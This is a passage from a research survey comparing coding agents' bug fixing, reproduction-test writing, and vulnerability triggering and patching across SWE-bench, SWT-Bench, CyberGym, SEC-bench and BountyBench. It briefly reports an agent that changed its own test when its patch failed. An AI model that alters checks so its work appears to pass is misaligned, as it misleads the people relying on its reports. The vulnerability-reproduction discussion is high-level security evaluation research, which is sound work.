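| Repair | Mistakes in the details | Getting a condition or an edge case wrong | Only in code that builds the input |
| Repair | Incomplete repair | Changing one class but not a related one | No |
| Repair | Interference from the issue | Adopting a suggested fix that breaks other cases | No |
| Verification | Failed reproduction or testing | Misreading the output of a test | Yes |
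| Verification | Unproductive iteration | Making nearly the same edit again and again | Yes |
| Verification | Lost context | Forgetting the original goal | Yes |

The function that crashes may not be the one that needs the fix. In one SymPy issue, a function crashed because a function in another file had passed it an empty list of values. The agent changed the function that crashed, but it should have added a check to the caller.

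A patch also has to fit the project's conventions. Another issue reported that Django's password-reset links kept working after a user changed their email address. Django lets each project choose the name of its email field and provides a function to look it up. The agent's patch instead read the address from a field called "email", so it worked only for projects that used that name.

Finally, a fix can break something else. An agent working on SymPy followed the change suggested in an issue, which corrected the reported calculation but made others wrong. Aggarwal and Hu's data suggest this is common. Of the 812 failed patches for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 51% failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Most of the others had presumably broken existing behaviour.

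Changes across several files were especially hard for these systems. They resolved 55–58% of the issues that developers had fixed in one file, but when the fix spanned several files, OpenHands resolved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools + Claude 11.3%. Such patches can also contain several independent mistakes. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) points out that patches for SWE-bench Pro often run to hundreds of lines, and a single mistake can be enough to fail the task.

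Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge, and 10% to trouble with the software environment. But failures of reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate. In one Django issue, the agent had to pass security settings to a PostgreSQL program through environment variables, but it passed them as command-line arguments. When Liu and colleagues added a second agent, running the same model, to review the first one's plans, the reviewer pointed out the mistake. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it when planning the edit.

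With the reviewer, OpenHands resolved 24 of 108 issues it had previously failed. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, resolved seven of them without a reviewer. The experiment didn't give the original agent a second attempt on its own, so some of the 24 may have come simply from trying again.

### Where failed runs first go wrong

A failed run can contain several mistakes, and an early one may cause the rest. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns each failed run on SWE-bench Verified to the earliest stage that went wrong. The runs came from three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, all in the same agent scaffold. GPT-5.5 chose the stage after reading the failed run and the names of the files that the official patch changed.

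The table shows the results for their default setup. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of runs that failed at implementation among those that had found the right file and lines.

| Model | Failed runs, out of 500 | File | Line | Implementation | Verification | Implementation failures among runs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 47% |
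| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 36% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% | 25% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% | 21% |

Implementation accounts for a third of the failures of the smallest and weakest model, and nearly two thirds of the largest Nemotron's. The larger model is no worse at editing, since it failed at implementation about 111 times, compared with 121 for the smallest, even though far more of its runs got that far. Implementation makes up a larger share of its failures because it failed at the file stage only about 28 times, compared with about 211 for the smallest.

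The implementation column probably also includes some good patches. GPT-5.5 diagnosed only runs that had failed the hidden tests, and its instructions didn't list an unfair test as a possible cause. A run that solved the problem in a different file could likewise count as a failure to find the right file. Human annotators mostly chose the same stage as GPT-5.5, but they checked only 50 of these diagnoses.

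The scaffold also affects where a model fails. When Fan and colleagues took away the Mistral model's tools for reading, searching and editing files and left it with only a command line, its share of failures at the file stage rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. The table's results therefore apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold, all of which score well below the 95% that leading models now reach on Verified.

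### Writing a correct edit and recognising it

An agent that writes several patches also has to choose which one to submit. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured this choice separately in *CodeMonkeys*. Their system, built mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first had a cheaper model read every non-test Python file and pick the relevant ones. It then wrote ten candidate edits per issue, each with its own test script, and chose one to submit.

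| Measure on SWE-bench Verified | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| The model had all the files that the official patch changed | 92.6% |
| At least one of the ten edits was correct | 69.8% |
| The submitted edit was correct | 57.4% |
| A randomly chosen edit would have been correct | 45.8% |

The 22.8-point gap between the first two rows is roughly the share of issues where the model had the right files but didn't write a correct edit in ten tries. It isn't exact because an agent can sometimes fix an issue without changing the same files as the developers.

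The next gap, 12.4 points, consists of issues (about one in eight) for which the system wrote a correct edit but submitted a different one. To choose an edit, the system ran all ten test scripts on all ten edits, kept the three edits that passed the most scripts, and let the model write further tests to decide among them. This recovered only about half of the 24 points between choosing at random and choosing a correct edit whenever there was one.

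These numbers are out of date, since the best current models resolve far more issues with a single submission than CodeMonkeys could with the best of ten. The distinction between writing a correct edit and recognising one still matters, and it is one of the clearest differences between the two tasks. A reproducer with ten candidate inputs can run each one on the vulnerable program and discard those that don't crash it. This removes most bad candidates without deciding what correct behaviour is, though the reproducer may still pick an input that causes the wrong crash. A fixer's own tests, by contrast, may contain the same misunderstanding as its patch, so a wrong patch can pass them.

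### Reaching the right code and still failing

More recent studies examine what agents do after they reach the right code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs with the official patches. In two scaffolds, the five stronger models, including GPT-5, had edited at least half of the right functions in 60–69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified. This standard is looser than that of Majgaonkar and colleagues, who required a patch to match every function.

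Kim and colleagues then classified 914 of these failures, from all seven models they ran in SWE-agent:

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived | 266 | 29.1% |
| Wrote something close to the official fix, then overwrote or damaged it | 97 | 10.6% |
| Changed the right place with the wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
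| Changed the wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Left the fix incomplete or missed an edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| Seemed to understand the fix but didn't make it | 16 | 1.8% |

Even among runs that had supposedly reached the right functions, about a sixth of the failures were partly failures of localization. The categories depend on simple rules, such as how many words and symbols an edit shares with the official patch, so they are more reliable for describing what happened than for explaining why.

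The best-supported finding is also the smallest, covering only five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the official fix and later destroyed it. Kim and colleagues recovered the five edits, and all passed the full set of tests. A system that saved promising edits could have prevented these failures, but only if it could tell which edits were promising.

On some benchmarks, wrong edits account for a minority of failures. On PolyBench Verified, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, GPT-5 had reached and edited the right functions in only 31.2% of its failures. In another 41.3%, it had opened the right files but not looked at enough of the right functions. *RepoLaunch* (2026) also found localization to be a major cause of failure on a newer set of issues in several languages. The same study reports that loops of failed editing commands accounted for 23.4% of failures with GPT-4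 but less than 4% with newer models. Agents can now largely handle the mechanics of changing a file, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in deciding what to change.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 runs on Verified with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Depending on the model and scaffold, 92–96% of runs changed at least one file from the official patch, but only 64–78% resolved the issue. GPT-5.4 changed all the necessary files in 86.2% of runs in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 82.2% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Its resolve rates differed much more, at 78.4% in Codex and 64.2% in OpenCode. Most of the gap in resolve rates therefore seems to have arisen after the agent had found the files. Runs in OpenCode were shorter, and a larger share of their actions failed, but the study doesn't establish that either caused the lower score.

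*SWE-Next* (2026) classed 75.7% of failed runs on its own tasks as failures of patch quality. In most of these, the agent found the right part of the program and wrote a sensible patch, but overlooked an edge case, a detail of the expected behaviour, or a rule that the program's data must always satisfy.

Some of these failures resemble failures in reproduction. An agent that keeps rewriting the same function is like the one that tried eight variants of the same wrong idea on the mruby vulnerability. Liu and colleagues also describe an agent that changed its own test when its patch failed, which is much like building a mock project and triggering a flaw in that.

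A CVE reproducer can't break existing behaviour, because it doesn't change the program. Reproduction also has no equivalent of fixing only part of a bug, since a reproducer has to trigger the flaw only once. An agent can discard a correct answer in either task, but this should be rarer in reproduction, where a correct input produces a visible crash. The five agents that wrote the official fix and then discarded it had no comparable signal that they were finished.

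## Is reproducing a vulnerability closer to writing a failing test than to fixing a bug?

Reproducing a vulnerability is closer to writing a failing test than to fixing a bug. A reproduction test and a triggering input both show that a problem exists without changing the program, and graders check both by running them before and after the developers' fix. The main difference is that a test usually has to state what the program should have done. Someone fixing a bug needs to know this too, but someone reproducing a vulnerability can often rely on a sanitizer to detect the error.

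### The same task turned around

In SWE-bench, the tests are set in advance and the agent writes the patch. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) reversed these roles in *SWT-Bench*, keeping SWE-bench's issues and the developers' patches but asking agents to write the tests. Any repair task with a known good patch can become a test-writing task in this way.

Let R be the original code, X* the developers' patch, and R∘X* the code after that patch. The benchmarks then ask for the following:

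- **SWE-bench:** a patch X such that every fixed test passes on R∘X.
- **SWT-Bench:** a set of tests of which at least one fails on R and passes on R∘X*, and none fails on R∘X*.
- **CyberGym:** an input that crashes R and doesn't crash R∘X*.

SWT-Bench and CyberGym have almost the same condition for success. In both, one test or input that exposes the bug is enough, whereas a patch has to work for every input. Both also reject a test or input that fails both before and after the fix. A test with a typo fails on both versions of the code, and an input that triggers a different bug usually crashes both builds.

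Scores on SWT-Bench have risen a lot since 2024, when SWE-agent with GPT-4 reproduced 15.9% of the 276 issues in the benchmark's Lite version, or 18.5% when instructed to run its tests before submitting them. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 58.43% on Lite and 70.30% on the Verified version with GPT-5-mini, a small model, at about $0.14 per issue. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports 78.9% on issues from Verified with the same model, in a system that writes the test and the fix together.

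Java seems harder. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) introduces a similar benchmark of 250 Java issues, on which its system reached 46.4% with GPT-5.2.

ReProAgent divides test writing into four stages, most of which would also suit a CVE reproducer. The agent locates the bug, traces the calls that lead to it, plans a test, and then writes and runs it. The plan includes the test's expected result, which a reproducer of a memory flaw doesn't need.

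None of these studies ran the same agents on both SWT-Bench and CyberGym, so the argument that the two tasks are similar is based on the work each requires, not on agents' scores.

### What a test can do that an input can't

A test can call the faulty code directly. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Django's messages framework, which shows short notices to a website's users. When Django stored a message with an empty string in one field and read it back, the field contained None, Python's value for "nothing". The person who reported the bug found it on a live site, where a page failed after a redirect.

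ReProAgent's test created a message, passed it through Django's encoder and decoder, and checked the field, all without a website, redirect or page. A triggering input for the same bug would have to be a request that made a running Django site store such a message and display it later. The test therefore skipped most of step 5, which is working out how outside input reaches the fault.

However, the test must specify what counts as wrong. Encoding and decoding the message doesn't cause a crash, so the test must assert that the empty string is preserved. The issue included this expected result and a short script that showed the bug, but two earlier test-writing systems, LIBRO and Issue2Test, failed on it.

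A test may also depend on code that doesn't exist yet. If a fix adds a new function, a test that calls it can't compile on the old Java code. Ahmed and Shinnar count the failed compilation as a failing test. But the test must also pass after the fix, so its writer has to know or guess the name the developers will choose. A file sent to an existing program to reproduce a vulnerability doesn't depend on such names.

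SWT-Bench doesn't always require a test to specify the full correct output, though. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares three tests for a SymPy bug that changed a formula's meaning by omitting the brackets around certain denominators. The first test requires the exact correct output, while the second requires only that the output differ from the known wrong one. The third expects a simplified formula, which an incorrect fix produces but the developers' fix doesn't.

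SWT-Bench accepts the first two tests. It calls the first kind rigorous and the second lax, because a lax test also passes with many incorrect fixes. A lax test like the SymPy one works much like a sanitizer, which can report an illegal memory access without being given the correct return value.

AssertFlip, a test-writing system, first writes a test that passes on the faulty code, and so records the wrong behaviour, and then reverses the check. In principle, this requires little information about the right behaviour.

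### Why reproduction tests fail

Writing a test would have more in common with fixing a bug if the hard part were stating the correct result. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether it is. The researchers examined 994 tests written by AssertFlip and OpenHands, each running GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and classified the 435 that failed. The table regroups their categories, and its last column is a judgement about the nearest equivalent in CVE reproduction.

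| What went wrong | Failures | Equivalent in CVE reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| The environment failed, a file was missing, or there was no test | 131 (30%) | A build or submission that doesn't work |
| The test called a library wrongly | 101 (23%) | The same mistake, if the input is a script |
| The test didn't create the conditions for the bug | 100 (23%) | An input that misses the triggering condition |
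| The test expected the wrong result or format | 84 (19%) | None, if a sanitizer judges |
| The agent misread a requirement | 19 (4%) | A misread description |

Only about a fifth of the failures clearly came from tests that expected the wrong result. In one, for an IndexError in the astronomy library Astropy, the test accepted only an empty list, although a list of valid file formats would also have been correct. Most of the other failures happened because the test didn't run properly or never triggered the bug, and a reproducer can fail in both ways too.

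This probably understates how much getting the expected result right matters for stronger models. If a test can't run, we can't tell whether its expected result was right. In OpenHands, environment errors affected 41% of GPT-4o-mini's tests but 7% of GPT-5-mini's. Misread requirements were slightly more common with GPT-5-mini, apparently because more of its tests ran far enough to fail that way.

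Filippelli and colleagues also added hints to 11 issues whose tests had failed, and seven of the new tests succeeded. The hints worked for all three tests with wrong expectations and both tests with wrong inputs, but for only two of the six that misused a library. There were few cases, and some hints contained part of the answer, so these results are weak evidence about which kind of mistake is easiest to correct.

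### Do agents reproduce the issues they can fix?

Mündler and colleagues compared the issues that SWE-agent could reproduce with those it could fix. Of 276 issues, the agent reproduced 44 and fixed 50, but did both for only seven. If the two results were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 44 × 50 / 276, or about eight, so knowing that the agent had reproduced an issue did not help predict whether it could fix it. A simpler method without an agent gave a similar result, with 26 issues reproduced, 16 fixed and one in common, against an expected 1.5.

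Mündler and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct tasks of different difficulty, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence. Even an overlap of 12, 50% more than expected, would have fallen just short of statistical significance. GPT-4 also failed on most issues in both tasks, sometimes because it couldn't produce a correctly formatted change to a file. Such failures have little to do with the particular issue, so they could hide a real connection between the tasks.

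Newer results point the other way. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* had OpenHands with GPT-5-mini write a fix and a test for each issue in a single run. The paper's figures imply the following counts for 433 issues:

| | Correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|
| Test accepted | 233 | 80 |
| Test rejected | 34 | 86 |

The agent fixed 74% of the issues for which it wrote an acceptable test and 28% of the rest. Both the fix and the test were wrong in 86 cases, 1.87 times the 46 expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

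Unlike in the 2024 comparison, the fix and the test came from the same run. An agent that misunderstands an issue early is likely to build the misunderstanding into both.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It used tests from four separate test-writing systems and measured how often a fixer that never saw those tests resolved the same issues. The fixer succeeded on 68.4% of issues where the test was acceptable and 44.5% where it wasn't. An issue could count up to four times, once for each system, so the 1,578 cases are not independent. The gap is still large, and a misreading within a single run can't explain it.

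So the 2024 result probably doesn't hold for newer agents. For them, issues that are easy to reproduce also tend to be easy to fix. This may not reflect a shared skill, since both tasks are harder when the issue is vague and easier when it includes a working example. In the single-run experiment, the agent still succeeded at only one of the two tasks on 114 issues, about a quarter of the total.

Writing a fix and a reproduction test together doesn't seem to hurt either. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, tested this on 120 bugs at Google in six programming languages. Agents that did both produced plausible fixes for at least as many bugs as agents that wrote only fixes, and tests for at least as many as agents that wrote only tests.

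*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* found that doing both jobs, rather than one alone, raised the share of acceptable tests by 11.8 percentage points and the share of correct fixes by 3.0. Working on a fix may show the agent what result the test should expect. But when Mündler and colleagues simply gave GPT-4 the developers' patch and the files it changed, its success rate at writing tests rose only from 8.1% to 10.5%, and an incorrect patch with its files helped just as much. Telling it which test file to change raised the rate to 15.1%.

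### Do fixers choose to reproduce the bug?

SWE-bench gives no credit for a reproduction test, so agents can decide whether to write one. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), scaffolds with a fixed sequence of steps often include a step for reproducing the issue, while agents that choose their own steps may write a patch without trying to reproduce it.

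*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what six models did when they were free to choose whether to write tests. All six worked on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified in the same simple scaffold. The models date from 2025, and the best scores on Verified are now above 95%.

| Model | Issues where it wrote a test file | Issues resolved |
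|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still came close to the best score. It may have reproduced more bugs than the table shows, because Chen and colleagues counted only files named as tests and missed scripts with other names and short commands typed straight into Python. The count can also overstate reproduction, since a test file may check a finished patch without having reproduced the bug.

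Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every issue and resolved 359 of the 500, as many as before. It resolved 27 issues it had previously missed, but failed on 27 it had previously resolved. Gemini 3 Pro resolved five fewer issues when given the same request. When they told the other two models not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 13 fewer issues and read 49% fewer tokens, while DeepSeek resolved nine fewer and read 33% fewer tokens.

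None of the differences in resolved issues was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that tests are useless, because Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. The original and new runs also differed in small ways, such as the scaffold version.

The totals may have changed so little because the agents mostly used their test files to look at what the program did, which they can also do without a test file. In the test files of all five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, commands that printed a value outnumbered checks that a value was right. For the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print commands and five checks.

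Good tests from another system do help a fixer. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, the fixer retried the issues with tests from the separate systems. Rigorous tests raised its success from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests left it at 69.5%, and tests that rejected the developers' fix lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%. Zhang and colleagues also found a modest benefit when they combined ReProAgent's tests with SWE-agent, which resolved 153 issues instead of 143.

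The result for lax tests matters most for the comparison with CVE reproduction. These tests triggered the reported bug, as a CVE reproduction's input does, but that alone didn't help the fixer. The tests that helped also ruled out wrong fixes. The paper split rigorous from lax tests at the median, and the two groups contained different issues, so the exact size of the gap isn't very reliable.

When Cheng and colleagues let agents choose when to write tests, the agents often wrote the fix first. Some then deleted the test before finishing, treating it as temporary. Human developers mostly write tests last too, according to studies that Cheng and colleagues cite. A CVE reproducer can't work in this order because there is no fix to start from.

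### What the agent sees and what the grader checks

In all three benchmarks, the agent can run part of the check itself, but the deciding part is hidden.

| Benchmark | What the agent can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Whether its patch passes the existing tests and its own tests | Whether the patch passes the developers' new tests |
| SWT-Bench | Whether its test fails on the original code | Whether the test passes after the developers' fix |
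| CyberGym | Whether its input crashes the unpatched program, and the sanitizer's report | Whether the input also crashes the patched program |

A test writer and a reproducer can thus each confirm that something fails now, but not that the official fix will stop it. A crash is better evidence than a failing test, because a test can fail through its own mistakes. In 2024, SWE-agent wrote a test that failed on the original code for 48.2% of issues, but only about a third of those issues (16.7% of the total) had a test that also passed after the fix. By comparison, GPT-5.5 found the right crash for 126 of the 146 CyberGym vulnerabilities where it caused any crash, although it is a far newer model and had eight tries.

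Some systems try to make up for the missing half of the check. Ahmed and Shinnar have a model read the output of each failed test and judge whether it failed for the reason given in the issue. If not, the model rewrites the test, up to ten times. A CyberGym agent could similarly compare the sanitizer's report with the vulnerability description.

The original CyberGym instructions tell general-purpose agents to stop as soon as the program crashes, so an agent that follows them will stop even at a crash that the target vulnerability didn't cause. This may account for some of the 759 inputs in Wang and colleagues' experiments that also crashed the patched program.

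An agent fixing a bug can run its own test before and after its patch, but a pass shows only that the patch is consistent with the test. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 80 of the 166 wrong fixes came with a test that SWT-Bench would have accepted. The agent stopped when its test passed, although the bug was still there.

Interpreting a CyberGym score also requires knowing how much feedback the agent got. Du and colleagues passed notes from one attempt to the next, including whether the crash was the right one. Their score of 84.5% was therefore achieved with information from the patched build that an agent in CyberGym's ordinary setting doesn't get.

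The two-build check is reliable only if the patch fully fixes the flaw. While examining inputs that crashed patched programs, Wang and colleagues found 18 cases, in 15 projects, where the developers' patch was incomplete. In those cases, an agent could have reproduced the right vulnerability and still failed the check. Wang and colleagues replaced the patched builds with later versions that contained a complete fix.

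In Du and colleagues' experiments, the reference inputs for three vulnerabilities crashed both builds. Du and colleagues suggest that the check may be too coarse or that the patches may not exactly match the described flaws, though they allow that a suitable input might exist. They kept the three tasks in their total, which probably limits the best possible score to 98.5%. Wang and colleagues had run every reference input on both builds when they made the benchmark, so it isn't clear why these three fail now.

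SWT-Bench had a similar problem on a larger scale. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the developers' own patch didn't reliably pass their tests. Some Django tests failed at random when a web request returned an error, and some slow SymPy tests timed out.

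## Do agents that patch a vulnerability well also reproduce it well?

Models that patch vulnerabilities well also tend to reproduce them well when they run in the same scaffold. But changing the scaffold can more than double a model's patching score while shifting its triggering score by only a few tasks, and a tight budget lowers triggering scores far more than patching scores.

Comparing an agent's scores on CyberGym and SWE-bench can't show whether agents that patch well also reproduce well, because CyberGym is mostly C and C++ and SWE-bench is Python. An agent that does well on SWE-bench and badly on CyberGym may be bad at reproduction, or it may just be bad at C. The second explanation is plausible because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on the C issues in *Multi-SWE-bench* than on Python ones.

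A benchmark that uses the same vulnerabilities for both tasks removes this confusion. Because the code and the bug are identical, a gap between the two scores has to come from the tasks themselves or from how the benchmark sets them up and grades them.

### SEC-bench

In 2025, Lee and colleagues gave OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet all 200 of SEC-bench's vulnerabilities. It patched 34.0% of them and triggered 18.0%, the highest score on each task. They compared other models and scaffolds on a random sample of 80:

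| Model | Scaffold | Patched | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 31.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Aider | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| o3-mini | SWE-agent | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| o3-mini | OpenHands | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| o3-mini | Aider | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 26.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | Aider | 11.2% | 0.0% |

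Every combination patched more vulnerabilities than it triggered, and those that patched more also tended to trigger more, with a correlation of about 0.84. Because the correlation is between totals, it doesn't show whether an agent triggers the same vulnerabilities that it patches. Small differences between rows also mean little. Each vulnerability accounts for 1.25 percentage points, and when Lee and colleagues ran o3-mini in SWE-agent five times, its score had a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

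Lee and colleagues attribute the low triggering scores to the models' training, which consists mostly of text and gives them little practice with inputs that have to be right byte by byte. That may well be part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent also received different information. An agent that had to trigger the flaw received the code and a description with the sanitizer's error message. An agent that had to patch it also received the call stack and a working triggering input, which it could rerun after every edit, so steps 5 and 6 were already done for it.

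The check on patches was also easier to pass than the check on triggering inputs. A triggering input had to cause the right error in the right place, but no test checked whether a patched program's other functions still worked, so an agent could have passed by deleting the feature that contained the bug.

The construction of SEC-bench offers a second comparison. Each of its three agents saw only the candidates that had passed the stage before. The builder succeeded on 81.7%, the exploiter on 39.4% and the fixer on 69.2%, and multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate:

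0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 ≈ 0.223

Of the 898 candidates, 200 (22.3%) passed all three stages. The rates for each stage imply that about 164 dropped out at the build, 445 at the triggering input and 89 at the patch.

Triggering looks like by far the hardest stage, but the exploiter and the fixer could often start from existing inputs and fixes, so the 39.4% figure partly reflects how often a report contained a usable input. For UPX, a tool that compresses programs, many reports lacked detailed steps, and the exploiter succeeded on only 16.7% of the candidates that reached it. On matio, a library for MATLAB's data files, the exploiter succeeded more often than the fixer, at 68.4% versus 53.8%.

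Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the specialised agents with a single general one on 50 candidates. The specialised agents did better at building (90.0% against 72.0%) and fixing (81.2% against 58.3%), but hardly better at triggering (35.6% against 33.3%). This is at most a hint that what helps an agent patch a vulnerability may do little to help it trigger one, because the fixing rates come from only 16 and 12 cases.

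Current agents patch nearly every vulnerability in SEC-bench, at least by the benchmark's own check. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the current version of SEC-bench, which has 300 vulnerabilities, and 97.3% of the agent's patches passed.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SEC-bench, tests whether agents can trigger vulnerabilities in harder targets. It contains 344 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to examine and what types of flaw and error to expect, but gets no description of the bug. In May, GPT-5.5 triggered 58.4% of them. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

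GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 97.3% for patching and 79.1% for triggering are not directly comparable, because SEC-bench Pro has no patching task and the two scores come from different vulnerabilities in programs of very different size.

CyberGym's scores for triggering vulnerabilities aren't a good substitute either. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym but only 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro. *AgenticRepair* (2026) notes that even the original SEC-bench differs from CyberGym, because it runs each program through its normal entry point, while CyberGym feeds inputs to small drivers that exist only for fuzzing.

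### One model in two scaffolds

*BountyBench* separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold better than SEC-bench does. It tests agents on both exploiting and patching the same 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems, many of them web applications or Python packages. An exploit must cause a specified effect, such as deleting another user's project, so the exploiting task is somewhat stricter than reproduction. The table gives the 2025 results, with up to three attempts per task.

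| Scaffold | Model | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex | o3 | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex | o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom | o3 | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom | DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Two models ran in two scaffolds each. o3 patched 35.0% of the vulnerabilities in the custom scaffold, which offers only a command line, and 90.0% in Codex. It patched 22 more vulnerabilities in Codex but exploited only four more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 11 more in Claude Code than in the custom scaffold and exploited four fewer.

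If exploiting and patching were a single ability, changing the scaffold should have moved both scores together. *BountyBench* suggests that the coding scaffolds' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but may only add complexity to an exploit. The correlation between exploiting and patching is about 0.80 among the five models in the custom scaffold, but only about 0.12 across all eight rows. Five models are too few for the 0.80 to be strong evidence, though it is close to the figure from SEC-bench.

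Refusals make the comparison slightly less reliable. Codex refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, while o3 in the custom scaffold refused only 0.37% of the time. Some of Codex's failed exploits may therefore be tasks that the model could have done.

Unlike in SEC-bench, agents in the custom scaffold exploited vulnerabilities about as well as they patched them, and three of the five models exploited more than they patched. One likely reason is that the exploiting agents had more information. They received the full report, often with steps to reproduce the flaw, and the check that their exploit had to pass. The patching check was also stricter than SEC-bench's, since a patch had to keep the server healthy and pass the project's tests.

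Whether patching or reproducing is harder also depends on the kind of flaw. In Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications, a user could delete a project that belonged to another organisation because the code never checked who owned it. A successful exploit logged in and requested the deletion, and a successful patch added one condition to a database query. The exploit didn't need a malformed file, and neither task is obviously harder.

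### Patching a given crash and finding one unaided

CyberGym-E2E, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, has two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives a triggering input and the crash log, and its patch must stop the crash and pass the developers' tests. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the code and a working build, but no vulnerability description or triggering input. It has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and then patch it. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the row without a cost cap.

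| Model and scaffold | Patched a given vulnerability | Triggered any vulnerability unaided | Also patched it | Fixed the intended vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First 615 tasks* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 68.9% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
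| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| *All 920 tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

On the first 615 tasks, patching scores ranged from 58.5% to 82.3% and triggering scores from 9.3% to 30.2%. GPT-5.2-Codex was the worst of the five models at patching and the best at triggering, so a model's rank in one skill would not have reliably predicted its rank in the other. In the newer set, GPT-5.4 had the highest scores for both skills among the capped runs. The three newer models were within about four points of each other at patching but up to 28 points apart at triggering.

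Much of that 28-point spread comes from model prices. Claude Opus costs far more per token than its rivals, and more than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 cap. Without a cap, Opus 4.6 triggered 66.3% instead of 39.7%, which almost matched GPT-5.4, while its patching score rose by only 1.7 points.

The cap probably also explains GPT-5.2-Codex's first place in triggering. Without the cap, Opus 4.5 both triggered and patched the vulnerability in 34.1% of tasks, so it triggered at least that many, compared with GPT-5.2-Codex's 30.2%. Opus 4.5 was already the best patcher. GPT-5.2-Codex might also have gained from a larger budget, since its end-to-end score rose from 14.5% at $5 to 20.7% at $10. The reversal at the top of the table is therefore weak evidence that patching and triggering are opposed skills.

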